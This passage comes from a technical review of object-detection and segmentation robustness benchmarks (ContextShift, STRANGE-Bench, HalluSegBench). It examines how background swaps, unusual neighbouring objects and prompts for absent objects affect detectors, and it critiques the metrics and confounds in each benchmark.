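The second part can't explain the result on unedited photographs, in which the arrangement and lighting are real. That result could arise because the kinds of object differ along the NPMI scale. An object that appears nearly everywhere can't have a high NPMI with any one scene. If people appeared in half of all images, and the 365 scenes were equally common, the maximum NPMI between "person" and any scene would be 1/8.5, or about 0.12. For an object in 1% of images, the maximum would be 0.78. The top fifth of the unedited pairs runs from 0.04 to 0.70, so the upper part must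 be rarer, more specialised objects. These may be harder to detect for other reasons, such as small size or crowded surroundings. The same limit applies to pasted objects. Comparing results within each class, at matched object sizes, would show whether the drop at the top is real.

Another of the paper's checks weakens the evidence that AP drops on the most typical backgrounds. The researchers repeated the pasting test with backgrounds ranked by how often object and scene occur together, without correcting for how common each is. AP rose steeply from the rarest pairings and then levelled off, with no decline at the high end. They attribute this to the cruder measure, which can't separate the more typical scenes, but it could equally mean that the decline depends on using NPMI. The finding that unlikely scenes lower AP is better supported, because the effect is much larger and appears under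 both measures.

### What the design builds in

Predictions and false alarms fall partly because the new backgrounds are empty. In a photograph of a dog in a living room, a detector might find the dog and also report two unlabelled objects in the clutter. If the dog is moved to an empty beach and the detector reports only the dog, the number of predictions has fallen by two thirds without any error.

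In the test with backgrounds ranked by raw frequency, all five detectors returned 32% to 39% fewer boxes, but misses fell by 11% for D-FINE and 15% for YOLO26M and rose by 19% for Faster R-CNN and 23% for RF-DETR. D-FINE and YOLO26M found more of the objects with about a third fewer boxes, so they must have made fewer false alarms. A drop in predictions alone is therefore not a sign of failure, and the part of the "suppression" pattern that matters is the increase in misses.

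Those increases can also mislead, because they are percentages of small numbers. A detector that misses 4 objects in 100 on the original images and 10 on new backgrounds has 150% more misses, though it still finds 90% of the objects. The real figures are probably similar. YOLO26M's misses rose by 159%, but it kept 93% of its AP50. Faster R-CNN had the largest rise in misses of the five detectors but the second-best rAUC. In the test on all photographs, where detectors probably missed more objects on the original images, the percentage increases were less than half as large.

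Pasting an object into a new scene can also leave traces, and *Cut, Paste and Learn* (Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert, 2017) showed how sensitive detectors can be to them. The paper trained detectors to find particular groceries, such as one brand of cereal, using images of the products pasted into kitchen and office scenes. A detector trained with plain pasting reached an AP50 of 65.9 on real photographs. One trained on the same products in the same places, but pasted with several kinds of blending, reached 73.7. The first detector had probably learned, in part, to find the cut edges. ContextShift's detectors were not trained on pasted objects, so they had not learned to do this, but an odd edge or mismatched lighting could still affect their results.

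Zlotnikov and colleagues tried five levels of blending, from raw cut-and-paste to heavy smoothing. The size of the effect varied, but the relation between NPMI and performance had the same shape at every level. They also ranked backgrounds by a meaningless score, the similarity in spelling between descriptions of the object alone and in the scene. The curves were flat, as expected, but misses still rose by 40% to 126%, which shows the average effect of a new background.

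Neither check separates the effect of a new scene from the effect of cutting out and pasting the object, since every edited image involves both. Pasting each object back onto its own background would separate them, and Fatima and colleagues included that condition in their classification test. The closest ContextShift comes is its comparison along the NPMI scale. Objects on backgrounds in the middle of the scale went through the same pasting and lost only 3.6% of their candidates, so pasting alone can't easily explain the 22.5% loss on unlikely backgrounds. Pasting could still contribute, because an object from a sunny street will usually match the light of another street better than that of a cellar.

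### Milder results from earlier pasting tests

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted objects from one photograph into another and found that moving a pasted object slightly could change how a detector labelled it and other objects in the scene. Borji's pasting test did something similar on a larger scale, using 100 photographs from a fashion dataset as backgrounds. The four detectors' average AP50 ranged from 50.2 for Faster R-CNN to 65.1 for FCOS. Borji saw no dramatic failure, apart from surfboards, ovens and a few other weaknesses.

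Much of the apparent conflict with ContextShift's figure of up to 227% more misses comes from the choice of score. Borji reported AP, and ContextShift's detectors kept 78% to 93% of their AP50 on real scenes, which isn't a dramatic failure either. Borji also didn't test the same nine objects in normal settings, so he could not have detected a moderate loss. With nine objects, the average depends heavily on which ones he picked.

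Borji's tests on blank backgrounds agree better with ContextShift. When he placed each COCO object alone on white, without its neighbours, FCOS's AP on small objects fell from 26.5 to 8.5, a much larger loss than when he blanked out only the background. These tests also show how much the number of predictions depends on the confidence threshold. Borji counted boxes at any confidence, and on 36,781 white images with one object each, FCOS returned 1.3 million boxes and another detector, SSD512, returned 2.2 million. ContextShift counts only boxes with confidence above 0.25 and finds fewer of them after the background changes.

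*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* also found a mild effect. Its researchers pasted seals from 44 drone photographs into 15 settings each, including offices and cities, and their detector missed the seals in only 42 of 660 images (6.4%). The miss rate was highest on beaches (31.8%), rocky ground (18.2%) and winter scenes (15.9%), where sand, rock or snow may have hidden the animals' features. A seal is much less unusual on a beach than in an office, so these misses seem to come more from camouflage than from an unusual setting. NPMI can't distinguish the two, because it doesn't measure whether a background resembles the object in colour or texture. In some settings, such as clouds and photo studios, the detector also reported seals that were not there. A new background can therefore increase false alarms if it contains things the detector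 mistakes for the target, but ContextShift's filtered scenes mostly don't contain such things.

The seal detector was trained to find a single class in images from one place, Glacier Bay. Every labelled example showed seals against similar ice and water, and with no other classes to detect, the background could not help it tell classes apart. The background is more useful to a detector that has to distinguish 80 classes.

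### How it differs from COCO-C and COCO-O

Older robustness tests for detectors also change the test images, but they change the objects along with the background. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced COCO-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and snow, to COCO's validation images at five strengths. The main score is the average AP over all 75 combinations. One Faster R-CNN model scored 18.2, about half its 36.3 on clean images.

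Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, collected 6,782 images of COCO's classes from the web instead. They come in six types: bad weather, paintings, handicrafts such as origami, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Faster R-CNN's AP fell from 37.4 on COCO to 16.4. Detectors that do better on COCO usually do better on COCO-O too, so Mao and colleagues fitted a line to 11 older detectors and score each new one by how far it lies above or below:

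effective robustness = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO

DETR, an early transformer detector, scored 42.0 on COCO and 17.1 on COCO-O, which is 1.8 below the 18.9 predicted from its COCO score. It beat Faster R-CNN on COCO-O, but by less than its lead on COCO would predict.

ContextShift tests whether a detector relies on context by keeping an object nearly the same and changing only what is around it. The previous two benchmarks cannot show this, because a detector that misses a sketched dog may do so because the sketch lacks fur or because it lacks a lawn in the background.

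Zlotnikov and colleagues argue that their benchmark also shows differences between detectors that COCO-O does not. On COCO-O, all five lost almost the same share of AP, between 49.6% and 50.8%. On ContextShift's real scenes, in the test on all photographs, the increase in misses ranged from 23.5% for YOLO26M to 71.8% for Faster R-CNN. But this compares a loss of AP with a percentage rise in misses, which varies more partly because each detector starts from a different number of misses. Measured by AP50, four of the five detectors have an rAUC between 0.75 and 0.79, and YOLO26M has 0.92. ContextShift therefore gives evidence that YOLO26M handles new backgrounds better, which COCO-O does not show. The ranking of the other four depends on the score, since Deformable DETR has the second-smallest rise in misses but ties for the lowest rAUC.

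### Retraining on edited images

If detectors miss objects because they have learned to expect certain surroundings, training on objects in unusual places should help. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training images, and then eight more times, each time adding about 11,000 images altered with one type of edit. They tested all nine models on 990 held-out photographs.

Every set of additions improved the results on unedited photographs. Reported AP50 rose from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.904, misses fell by 9% to 22%, and the models returned 22% to 36% more boxes. Noise backgrounds raised AP the most, more than real scenes did, and shrinking objects raised it almost as much. Since such different edits helped by similar amounts, the gain may come from added variety rather than from breaking the link between objects and scenes. Each model was trained only once, so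 some of the differences could be due to chance.

In every row of the results, AP50 and the number of missed objects per image add up to exactly 1, as in 0.877 and 0.123. This would make sense if the test scored one object per photograph and the reported AP were the share of those objects found. Such a score would ignore false alarms. The extra boxes may have landed on other real objects or on nothing, and the improvement on clean images is convincing only if they landed on real objects.

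Training on one type of edit mostly improved results on that same type. Training with rotated objects raised the rAUC on them from 0.594 to 0.823, and training with real backgrounds raised it on those from 0.346 to 0.385. The paper reports that training with real backgrounds also helped most on other edits, with a gain of 11.3 points over the baseline. This comparison is unfair because the baseline's average includes the test on real backgrounds, where every model scored very low, while the retrained model's average leaves it out. On the same four edits, the baseline averages 0.872 and the retrained model 0.880, a gain of less than one point.

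The baseline scored only 0.346 on real backgrounds, which is puzzling because the published version of the same detector scored 0.92 and 0.93 in the main tests. The scores come from different photographs and scenes, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. Until someone explains it, the retraining experiment provides little evidence about how far the original failures can be repaired.

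Earlier attempts to train on pasted objects also went less well. *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets* (Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid, 2018) found that accuracy dropped substantially when training objects were placed at unrealistic positions. In a follow-up, *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018), random placement did not beat ordinary training, whatever the blending method, and the researchers built a model to choose plausible positions instead. Random pasting had worked for Dwibedi and colleagues, whose detector had to recognise particular products that look much the same everywhere. The follow-up suggests that detecting a whole class, such as any chair, depends more on learning what usually surrounds it. ContextShift's edited images made up only about 9% of the training set, which may be few enough to add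 variety without teaching the detector to ignore surroundings.

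## Placing objects beside unusual neighbours: STRANGE-Bench

Gairola and colleagues tested whether a model recognises an object less well when its neighbours are unusual, such as when a skateboard is beside a cat instead of a person. They call this loss "typicality bias". Their test is narrower than pasting an object into a new scene, which changes everything around it at once. They looked for the bias in ordinary COCO photographs and in STRANGE-Bench, a set of generated pictures, some of which pair objects that never appear together in COCO's training images.

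### Sorting COCO photographs by neighbour

Both tests rank pairs of object classes by NPMI, which is based on how often the two classes appear together in COCO training images. Toasters and microwaves score high, toasters and cars score low, and toasters and giraffes never appear together. Gairola and colleagues take each class in turn as the "anchor". Among the classes that appear with it, the 20% with the highest NPMI are its typical partners and the 20% with the lowest are its atypical partners.

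A validation photograph belongs to an anchor's typical set if it shows the anchor, at least one typical partner and no atypical partner. It belongs to the atypical set if it shows the anchor, at least one atypical partner and no typical partner. Suppose microwaves are typical partners of toasters, cars are atypical and bowls are neither. A photograph of a toaster with a microwave and a bowl is then in the typical set, while a photograph of a toaster with a microwave and a car is in neither set.

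There were 3,501 typical photographs and only 389 atypical ones, so the researchers kept 465 of the typical ones, which gave each anchor about the same number in both sets. Sixteen of the 80 classes have no atypical photographs, and another 28 have only one or two. The table shows how many points lower each model scores on the atypical set than on the typical set.

| Model | What it does | Score | Gap |
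|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 | detects COCO's 80 classes | AP | 9.5 |
| Co-DINO, Swin-L (a larger network) | the same | AP | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | detects whatever a text prompt names | AP | 6.3 |
| DINOv3, frozen, with one trained layer | lists the classes in an image | F1 | 8.6 |
| CLIP | matches images with class names | mean AP | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP (CLIP's method, more data) | the same | mean AP | 11.0 |

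These gaps shouldn't be ranked in one list because they use different metrics. Loose boxes lower a detector's AP, but a classifier draws no boxes. F1, which combines precision and recall, changes when a label's score crosses 0.5, whereas AP depends only on the order of the scores. Choosing AP over F1 can more than double a gap. DINOv3, retrained with the paper's own remedy, has a gap of 3.9 points in F1 and, in a separate set of runs, 9.2 points in mean AP. OpenCLIP's gap of 11.0 points therefore doesn't mean that it depends on neighbours twice as much as the larger Co-DINO does. The two Co-DINO models are easier to compare because both gaps are in AP on the same photographs.

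### Other reasons the atypical photographs may be harder

The two sets contain different photographs, and Gairola and colleagues matched them only on the number of photographs per anchor. A toaster in a picture with a car may also be small, half hidden or mislabelled. The detector scores cover every labelled object in the photograph, so a neighbour that is hard to detect lowers them too.

The same doubt applies to CounterAnimal, a similar test for classifiers. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as sorting photographs of 45 kinds of animal by whether the surroundings are common or uncommon for that animal. CLIP models do much worse on photographs with uncommon surroundings, which suggests that they partly rely on the background. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background cues alone cannot explain the performance gaps in the CLIP models it re-examined.

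A stricter definition of "unusual" doesn't consistently widen the gap in COCO, as it should if unusual neighbours cause the gap. For Co-DINO with ordinary training, the gap is 9.2 points when the top and bottom halves of the partner list count as typical and atypical. It is 5.1 with the top and bottom 40%, 3.9 with 30%, 9.2 with 20% and 4.9 with 10%. The paper uses 20% because that cut keeps the most classes, but it also gave the largest gap, or tied for it, in seven of the eight training variants tested. The gap was above zero for every variant at every cut, so the atypical photographs seem to be harder, but its size depends heavily on which few hundred photographs are in the sets.

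Results on a second dataset, Objects365, suggest that some of the difficulty comes from the photographs themselves. Gairola and colleagues ran the COCO-trained Co-DINO on more than 8,000 Objects365 photographs. The gap was 2.4 points when they defined typical partners by COCO's statistics and 4.6 when they used Objects365's own. If the detector had learned a shortcut from COCO, the gap should have been larger under COCO's statistics. The fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier did show this pattern, with a gap of 13.8 points under COCO's statistics and 7.9 under Objects365's. The evidence for a learned shortcut is therefore stronger for the classifier than for the detector. However, the two definitions select different photographs, which could explain part of either difference.

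### Generating scenes that COCO lacks

Real photographs cannot cover the most unusual pairs. Of all pairs of COCO classes, 15.5% never appear together in the training images, and 49.1% never do in the smaller validation set. To cover such pairs, STRANGE-Bench uses 5,523 generated scenes containing 17,332 labelled objects.

The scenes fall into 17 tiers. Most tiers combine an anchor with one to five neighbours that are either all typical or all atypical. Two tiers show the anchor alone, on a natural or an unusual background. Three use neighbours that never appear with the anchor in COCO's training images, and two have an unusually small anchor. A scene goes through five stages:

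1. A program picks an anchor and adds neighbours one at a time. In a typical scene, each new object normally needs an NPMI of at least 0.1 with every object already chosen. In an atypical scene, it needs −0.1 or less, or no shared training image at all.
2. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, arranges the objects in boxes and writes a one-sentence caption that gives the position of each. Simple placement rules replace its layouts in 21% of the scenes.
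3. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large draws the caption, and SAM 3 looks for each named object. The generator gets up to three attempts, and the program keeps the first picture in which SAM 3 finds everything. The boxes around SAM 3's masks become the ground truth.
4. Grounding DINO searches the picture for all 80 COCO classes. The program rejects the scene if Grounding DINO reports an object that the caption did not ask for, or two of an object that should appear once.
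5. SAM 3 and another open-vocabulary detector, OWLv2, search again for uninvited objects. The program either excludes the region around such an object from scoring or, if the object would be typical company in an atypical scene, drops the scene. It also drops scenes with a missing object and trims matching tiers to equal size.

Of 12,375 planned scenes, 44.6% reached the benchmark. Scenes often took more than one attempt to generate, so only 27% of the 20,324 generated images were kept. About 1,000 of the discarded scenes had passed every check but were removed in the final trimming.

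Unlike the COCO photographs, this design controls for object size and caption wording. With the same number of neighbours, the median object's share of the picture differs by at most 0.7 percentage points between typical and atypical scenes. The instructions for writing captions used the same wording for both, so most captions differ only in the objects they name.

### What the filters remove

SAM 3 may itself depend on context, because one of its components uses the whole image to estimate whether the prompted object is present (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). The model multiplies this estimate by a separate score for each candidate region. If a toaster's region scores 0.9 but the model's estimate that the image contains a toaster is 0.4, the final score is 0.36.

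If unusual neighbours lower that estimate, SAM 3 could miss a clearly drawn toaster beside a giraffe, and the scene would never enter the benchmark. The remaining atypical scenes would then be those where the object is easy to recognise despite its neighbours, and the benchmark would understate the bias. SAM 3 found 95.9% of the requested objects within three attempts, which limits this effect but doesn't rule it out. If each object had a 95.9% chance of being found, independently of the others, SAM 3 would still miss at least one object in 19% of five-object scenes. Some of the missed objects were presumably never drawn, and the filter should remove those scenes. The published survival rates combine typical and atypical scenes, so they don't show whether the filter removes one kind more often.

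Grounding DINO is both an auditor and one of the models tested. As an auditor, it caused the rejection of 15% of pictures with no neighbours and 49% of those with four. Some of the extra objects it reported were real, but others may have been false alarms. If it reported a computer mouse beside a keyboard when there was no mouse, the audit removed the scene from the test. This excludes most of Grounding DINO's confident false alarms before it is tested, and Co-DINO doesn't get the same advantage. The audit never required Grounding DINO to find the requested objects, so its misses still count.

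Grounding DINO's average gap on STRANGE-Bench is 2.4 points, compared with 6.3 for Co-DINO with ordinary training. Its gap is also smaller on COCO photographs, which it was not used to audit. Grounding DINO may well depend less on neighbours than Co-DINO does, but the generated scenes cannot show how much less.

### More neighbours, larger gaps

The table gives scores on typical and then atypical scenes. With no neighbours, only the background differs.

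| Neighbours | Co-DINO, ResNet-50 (AP) | Grounding DINO (AP) | DINOv3, fine-tuned (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 / 87.9 | 94.9 / 95.0 | 91.3 / 92.0 |
| 1 | 90.5 / 87.0 | 95.0 / 94.4 | 91.0 / 79.2 |
| 2 | 87.3 / 79.0 | 93.3 / 89.7 | 89.2 / 64.2 |
| 3 | 86.9 / 78.4 | 92.4 / 88.2 | 88.3 / 54.0 |
| 4 | 85.5 / 77.3 | 90.9 / 87.2 | 88.6 / 48.0 |

An unusual background alone made little difference to these three models. With four neighbours, the classifier scored 40.6 points lower on atypical scenes than on typical ones. The detectors' gaps rose with a second neighbour and then changed little. Co-DINO's gap reached 10.8 with five neighbours, but all of those scenes were arranged using the placement rules, so they also differ in layout.

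Detectors may do better because they examine each region separately, whereas this classifier identifies every object from a single representation of the whole image. However, the metrics exaggerate the difference. If unusual neighbours lower a toaster's confidence score from 0.6 to 0.4, F1 counts the toaster as missed, but AP may not change.

Co-DINO did no worse on pairs of objects that never appear together in COCO than on pairs that rarely do. It scored 83.3 on the main never-seen tier, where scenes have one or two neighbours, compared with 87.0 on atypical scenes with one neighbour and 79.0 on those with two. The tiers overlap, because about half of the anchor-neighbour pairs in the atypical scenes also never appear together in COCO.

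Small anchors did not increase the gap, unlike the small objects in Fatima and colleagues' background test. With one neighbour and an anchor covering at most 4% of the picture, Co-DINO's gap was 2.2 points, compared with 3.5 in the ordinary one-neighbour scenes. The two tests may differ because STRANGE-Bench's captions specify uncluttered scenes with every object fully visible, so even a small anchor is easy to see.

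### Whether people can recognise the objects

Odd combinations of objects might be badly drawn. To check, Gairola and colleagues showed people 100 scenes with a lone anchor on a natural background and 100 scenes from the never-seen tier, and asked them to list every object they could identify. People named the anchor in 98.3% of the lone-anchor scenes and 97.3% of the never-seen scenes. On the same pictures, the fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

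The researchers ran this check on an earlier version of the benchmark, with one attempt per scene and no rule against missing objects. That version's pictures should be worse than the final version's, which makes the result more convincing, and bad drawing cannot explain the classifier's loss.

The check provides less evidence about detectors, because the only model in the comparison is a classifier, and the one with the largest gaps. It also provides little evidence about the COCO photographs. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022) notes that people also find it difficult to detect out-of-context objects. People barely needed context in STRANGE-Bench's tidy scenes, but they might need it to recognise a blurred toaster behind a car. Repeating the listing task on the 389 atypical COCO photographs and their typical counterparts would show how much of the performance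 gap between the two sets people share.

### What scale changes

Gairola and colleagues found that larger models have smaller gaps on STRANGE-Bench. The average gap fell from 16.5 points for the smallest OpenCLIP model to 11.0 for the largest, and from 28.1 to 19.8 for DINOv3. Among models of equal size, those trained on more data had larger gaps. The gap was 10.8 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and 14.7 for OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion. It rose from 19.3 for the first version of DINO to 23.9 for the third.

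The comparison of sizes is the less confounded of the two, because the models in each family share their training data. CLIP and OpenCLIP learned from different collections, and the versions of DINO differ in both training method and data, so any of these differences could explain the wider gaps. There is less evidence for detectors. The larger Co-DINO had a gap of 5.4 points on COCO photographs, and a version also trained on Objects365 had a gap of 5.7, so the extra data made almost no difference.

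Larger models also helped in an independent study of CLIP, though less. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted how often pairs of words appear together in the captions of 400 million training images. They generated 200,000 pictures that each pair an object from ImageNet with something else. Accuracy was 14.8 points lower for the least associated 5% of pairs than for the most associated 5%. With the largest model they tested, trained on the same data, the difference was 13.4 points.

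Sarridis and colleagues found nearly the opposite on UrbanCars, with more benefit from data than from model size. Their models differ in many ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either factor, but it makes "more data does not help" a risky general rule.

### Pasting unlikely partners into the training images

Gairola and colleagues' remedy, anchor-atypicality sampling, builds on an existing practice of pasting extra objects into training images. It takes the class of the largest object in an image as the anchor *a* and chooses each class *j* to paste with a probability that rises as the pair becomes less typical:

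P(*j* | *a*) ∝ exp(β · (1 − NPMI(*a*, *j*)) / 2)

With β = 0, every class is equally likely. The researchers use β = 3.5, which gives a class with an NPMI of 0.2 a weight of exp(1.4), or 4.1. A class with an NPMI of −0.2 gets 8.2, and one that never appears with the anchor gets 33.1, making it about eight times as likely to be pasted as the class with an NPMI of 0.2.

The full method also repeats the last part of training with 7,805 additional scenes from the STRANGE-Bench pipeline, then averages the resulting model's parameters with those of the model trained with only ordinary pasting. Either step could change the results even without the sampling rule. *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (2026) found that adding generated training images did not uniformly improve detectors.

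The table shows the gap on COCO photographs and the average gap on STRANGE-Bench with zero to four neighbours. XPaste pastes both real and generated objects. The first Grounding DINO row shows the released model without further training.

| Training | Co-DINO, ResNet-50 (AP) | Grounding DINO (AP) | DINOv3, fine-tuned (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.2 / 6.3 | 6.3 / 2.4 | 5.5 / 22.2 |
| Pasting real objects | 9.0 / 3.9 | 6.2 / 0.9 | 3.7 / 4.3 |
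| XPaste | 9.0 / 1.7 | 5.6 / 0.3 | 4.1 / −0.7 |
| Pasting real objects, with the new method | 8.5 / 2.1 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 4.0 / 1.2 |
| XPaste, with the new method | 8.8 / 1.0 | 6.0 / 0.3 | 3.9 / −0.8 |

The paper's main result is that the method cuts the gap by up to 23.0 points on generated scenes and 1.6 on COCO photographs. Both figures are for DINOv3 and compare the last row with ordinary training. Ordinary XPaste alone removes 22.9 of the 23.0 points and 1.4 of the 1.6. Gairola and colleagues argue that existing methods preserve the usual pairings, but they also describe XPaste as choosing classes uniformly. It therefore already pastes objects beside unusual neighbours, such as giraffes next to toasters, which probably explains why it does so well.

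The new method had some benefit over pasting real objects alone, raising Co-DINO's AP from 44.2 to 45.5 on atypical COCO photographs and from 53.2 to 54.0 on typical ones. With the frozen DINOv3, the sampling rule without the other two ingredients reduced the gap on generated scenes from 8.1 with XPaste to 6.0, but the gap on COCO photographs stayed at 5.9.

They also tried removing neighbours from training images, much as Shetty and colleagues had done for segmentation. This narrowed DINOv3's gap on generated scenes only slightly, from 20.0 to 18.2, and widened it on COCO photographs from 4.8 to 5.2. They attribute this to the fact that training on lone objects still gives a model no examples of objects beside unusual neighbours.

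For Co-DINO, pasting removes most of the gap on generated scenes but almost none of it on COCO photographs, so the two gaps probably have partly different causes. Some of the COCO gap may come from photographs that would be hard even with usual neighbours. Pasting may also help a model only on pictures that resemble its new training images, as Qu and Xie found with CLIP. Training on ImageNet photographs with a small object pasted in cut CLIP's accuracy gap on new pasted photographs from 10 points to 1, but had almost no effect on their generated pictures.

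### When models build and grade the test

The remedy and the benchmark both use images generated by Stable Diffusion, so a model could improve on STRANGE-Bench by adapting to that generator's style. They also use the same definition of "atypical". Gairola and colleagues tested these links in three ways.

The extra training scenes use only 40 of COCO's 80 classes, which leaves 3,234 benchmark scenes that contain only the other classes. The new method lowered the gap for Co-DINO with XPaste from 2.2 to 0.9 on those scenes, so the gain doesn't depend on having seen the same classes in generated scenes. The model could still have learned the generator's general style.

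They then used a second generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, to redraw some of these scenes from the same captions. With three neighbours, the new method lowered Co-DINO's gap from 2.8 to 1.8 and Grounding DINO's from 2.2 to 0.9. Only 67 typical and 67 atypical scenes passed the filters, so differences of about a point are uncertain. The second generator is also closely related to the first, and it made the generated objects that XPaste pastes. The same models filtered and labelled both sets of pictures. The check is evidence that the results don't depend on one particular generator, but they could still depend on this family of generators or on this pipeline.

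A test of the shared definition replaced COCO's NPMI scores with those of Objects365 throughout the remedy. The results changed by at most 0.3 points. The test was mild because the two sources agreed on 542 of the roughly 600 pairs allowed in the extra training scenes.

None of these checks shows whether an improvement on generated scenes carries over to photographs, and other work suggests that it may not. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, compared models on real and generated drone images. For debris on roads, four models ranked in the same order on both kinds of image. For traffic, a different detector ranked first on the generated images, and three of the six pairwise rankings among four detectors were reversed. The generated collections also had too few small objects.

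A similar reversal appears in Gairola and colleagues' own results for Co-DINO. Replacing ordinary training with XPaste raised AP on atypical generated scenes from 81.9 to 89.0 but lowered it on atypical COCO photographs from 44.0 to 43.0, so which training method looks better depends on whether the test images are generated or real.

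## Asking for an object that is not there: HalluSegBench

STRANGE-Bench tests whether a model finds an object among things it does not usually appear with. It is less informative about the opposite error, reporting an absent object, because its filters removed most pictures in which a detector had made that error. Models that take a text prompt are particularly at risk of it. A segmenter with a fixed list of classes labels a pixel "kettle" only if "kettle" scores higher than every other class, such as "jug" or "sink". A text-prompted segmenter gets a single phrase, such as "the kettle on the counter", and has no competing label to choose instead. In most of the datasets used to train and test such models, the phrase always describes something in the picture, so a model is never wrong to draw a mask. The model may then outline the coffee pot when asked for a kettle in a kitchen without one.

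*Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (Li, Juvekar and colleagues, 2025) introduced HalluSegBench to measure this error. It contains 3,673 image pairs covering 816 kinds of object. Each pair is a photograph and a copy edited to replace one object with a similar one, such as an elephant with a giraffe or a bowl with a teapot.

### Two images and two prompts

The photographs come from two datasets, RefCOCO and ReasonSeg. RefCOCO supplies "referring" prompts, which are short phrases such as "front zebra". ReasonSeg supplies "reasoning" prompts, which describe an object indirectly, as in "Where in the picture would be suitable for storing wine?" The benchmark has 1,934 pairs for training and 1,739 for testing.

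To make a pair, a vision-language model takes the photograph and the object's mask and proposes a replacement. The replacement must be a common object of similar size and shape that appears nowhere else in the picture and does not fit the original description. GPT-4o's image generator then makes the edit, with instructions to change only the object's region. Grounded SAM, an open-vocabulary segmenter, outlines the new object. People then discard pairs with visible artefacts or bad masks.

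Each pair gives four combinations of image and prompt. In one example, a yellow taxi replaces a blue bus.

| Image | Prompt | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with the bus | "blue bus" | outline the bus |
| Photograph with the bus | "yellow taxi" (text swap) | no mask |
| Edited copy with the taxi | "blue bus" (image edit) | no mask |
| Edited copy with the taxi | "yellow taxi" | outline the taxi |

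Because each image comes with one prompt that fits and one that doesn't, a model can't respond correctly to all four combinations by always drawing a mask, never drawing one, or detecting which images have been edited. However, none of the benchmark's scores uses the last combination. If the generator's style caused a model to find nothing in edited images, the model would get credit for drawing no mask for "blue bus", and its scores would not reflect that it had also missed the taxi.

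### Why overlap is not enough

The first two scores measure how much a model's overlap with the visible object falls when the prompt no longer fits:

text difference = IoU(mask for "bus" in the photograph, bus) − IoU(mask for "taxi" in the photograph, bus)

image difference = IoU(mask for "bus" in the photograph, bus) − IoU(mask for "bus" in the edited copy, taxi)

Larger differences are better. If a model outlines the bus with an IoU of 0.8 and still covers it with an IoU of 0.7 when asked for a taxi, the text difference is only 0.1. If it draws nothing for "taxi", the difference is 0.8.

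These differences combine how well a model outlines objects with how well it avoids false masks. A model that outlines objects with an IoU of 0.5 and never draws a false mask scores 0.5. So does a model with an IoU of 0.9 whose false masks overlap the visible object by 0.4. The differences also don't measure false masks that fall outside the visible object. If the model responds to "taxi" by outlining a shop, the overlap with the bus is zero, and it gets the same score as if it had drawn nothing.

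Comparing the false mask with the correct answer doesn't help either, because the correct answer is an empty mask. The two masks share no area, so the IoU is 0 whether the model marks one pixel or the whole image. If the model correctly marks nothing, the IoU is 0/0, which is undefined.

Li and colleagues therefore propose the Confusion Mask Score (CMS), which compares the false mask with the object that is actually there. If *M* is that object's true mask, *C* the part of the false mask that lies on it and *N* the rest of the false mask, then

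CMS = (α · |*C*| + |*N*|) / (α · |*M*|)

The bars denote numbers of pixels, and the paper sets the weight α to 3. Suppose the taxi covers 1,000 pixels and a model asked for the bus draws a mask of 800 pixels, 600 of them on the taxi. The score is (3 × 600 + 200)/(3 × 1,000) = 0.67. An empty mask scores 0, a mask that matches the taxi exactly scores 1, and a larger mask can score more than 1.

The weight reflects a judgement that mistaking one object for another is worse than marking background. A 2,000-pixel mask that misses the taxi completely also scores 0.67. With a weight of 1, the 800-pixel mask would score 0.8 and the 2,000-pixel mask would score 2.0.

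The score also depends on object size. In this example, the 200 stray pixels add 0.07, but they would add 0.67 if the taxi covered only 100 pixels. This may partly explain why small objects score so much worse. On referring prompts after an image edit, the model LISA-7B averaged 0.99 for small objects and 0.60 for large ones. A model that never marks any pixels gets a perfect CMS, so the score is only meaningful alongside the IoU differences.

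### Larger models and models that reason first

The table gives each result for text swaps and then for image edits. Lower is better for CMS, and higher is better for the IoU differences. LISA, PixelLM and GLaMM each connect a language model to a network that draws masks. Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner write out their reasoning before locating the object. SESAME had already been trained on prompts for absent objects, and RobustSeg is the new model that Li and colleagues trained.

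| Model | CMS, referring | CMS, reasoning | IoU difference, referring | IoU difference, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.44 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.28 | 0.30 / 0.24 |
| LISA-13B | 0.32 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.34 / 0.32 |
| PixelLM-7B | 0.47 / 0.73 | 0.43 / 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.23 |
| PixelLM-13B | 0.43 / 0.73 | 0.43 / 0.54 | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.31 |
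| GLaMM-7B | 0.42 / 0.61 | 0.36 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.32 |
| Seg-Zero | 0.45 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.24 / 0.30 |
| VisionReasoner | 0.82 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.86 | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.25 / 0.31 |
| SESAME-7B | 0.20 / 0.43 | 0.30 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.30 |
| RobustSeg | 0.11 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.61 / 0.53 | 0.41 / 0.32 |

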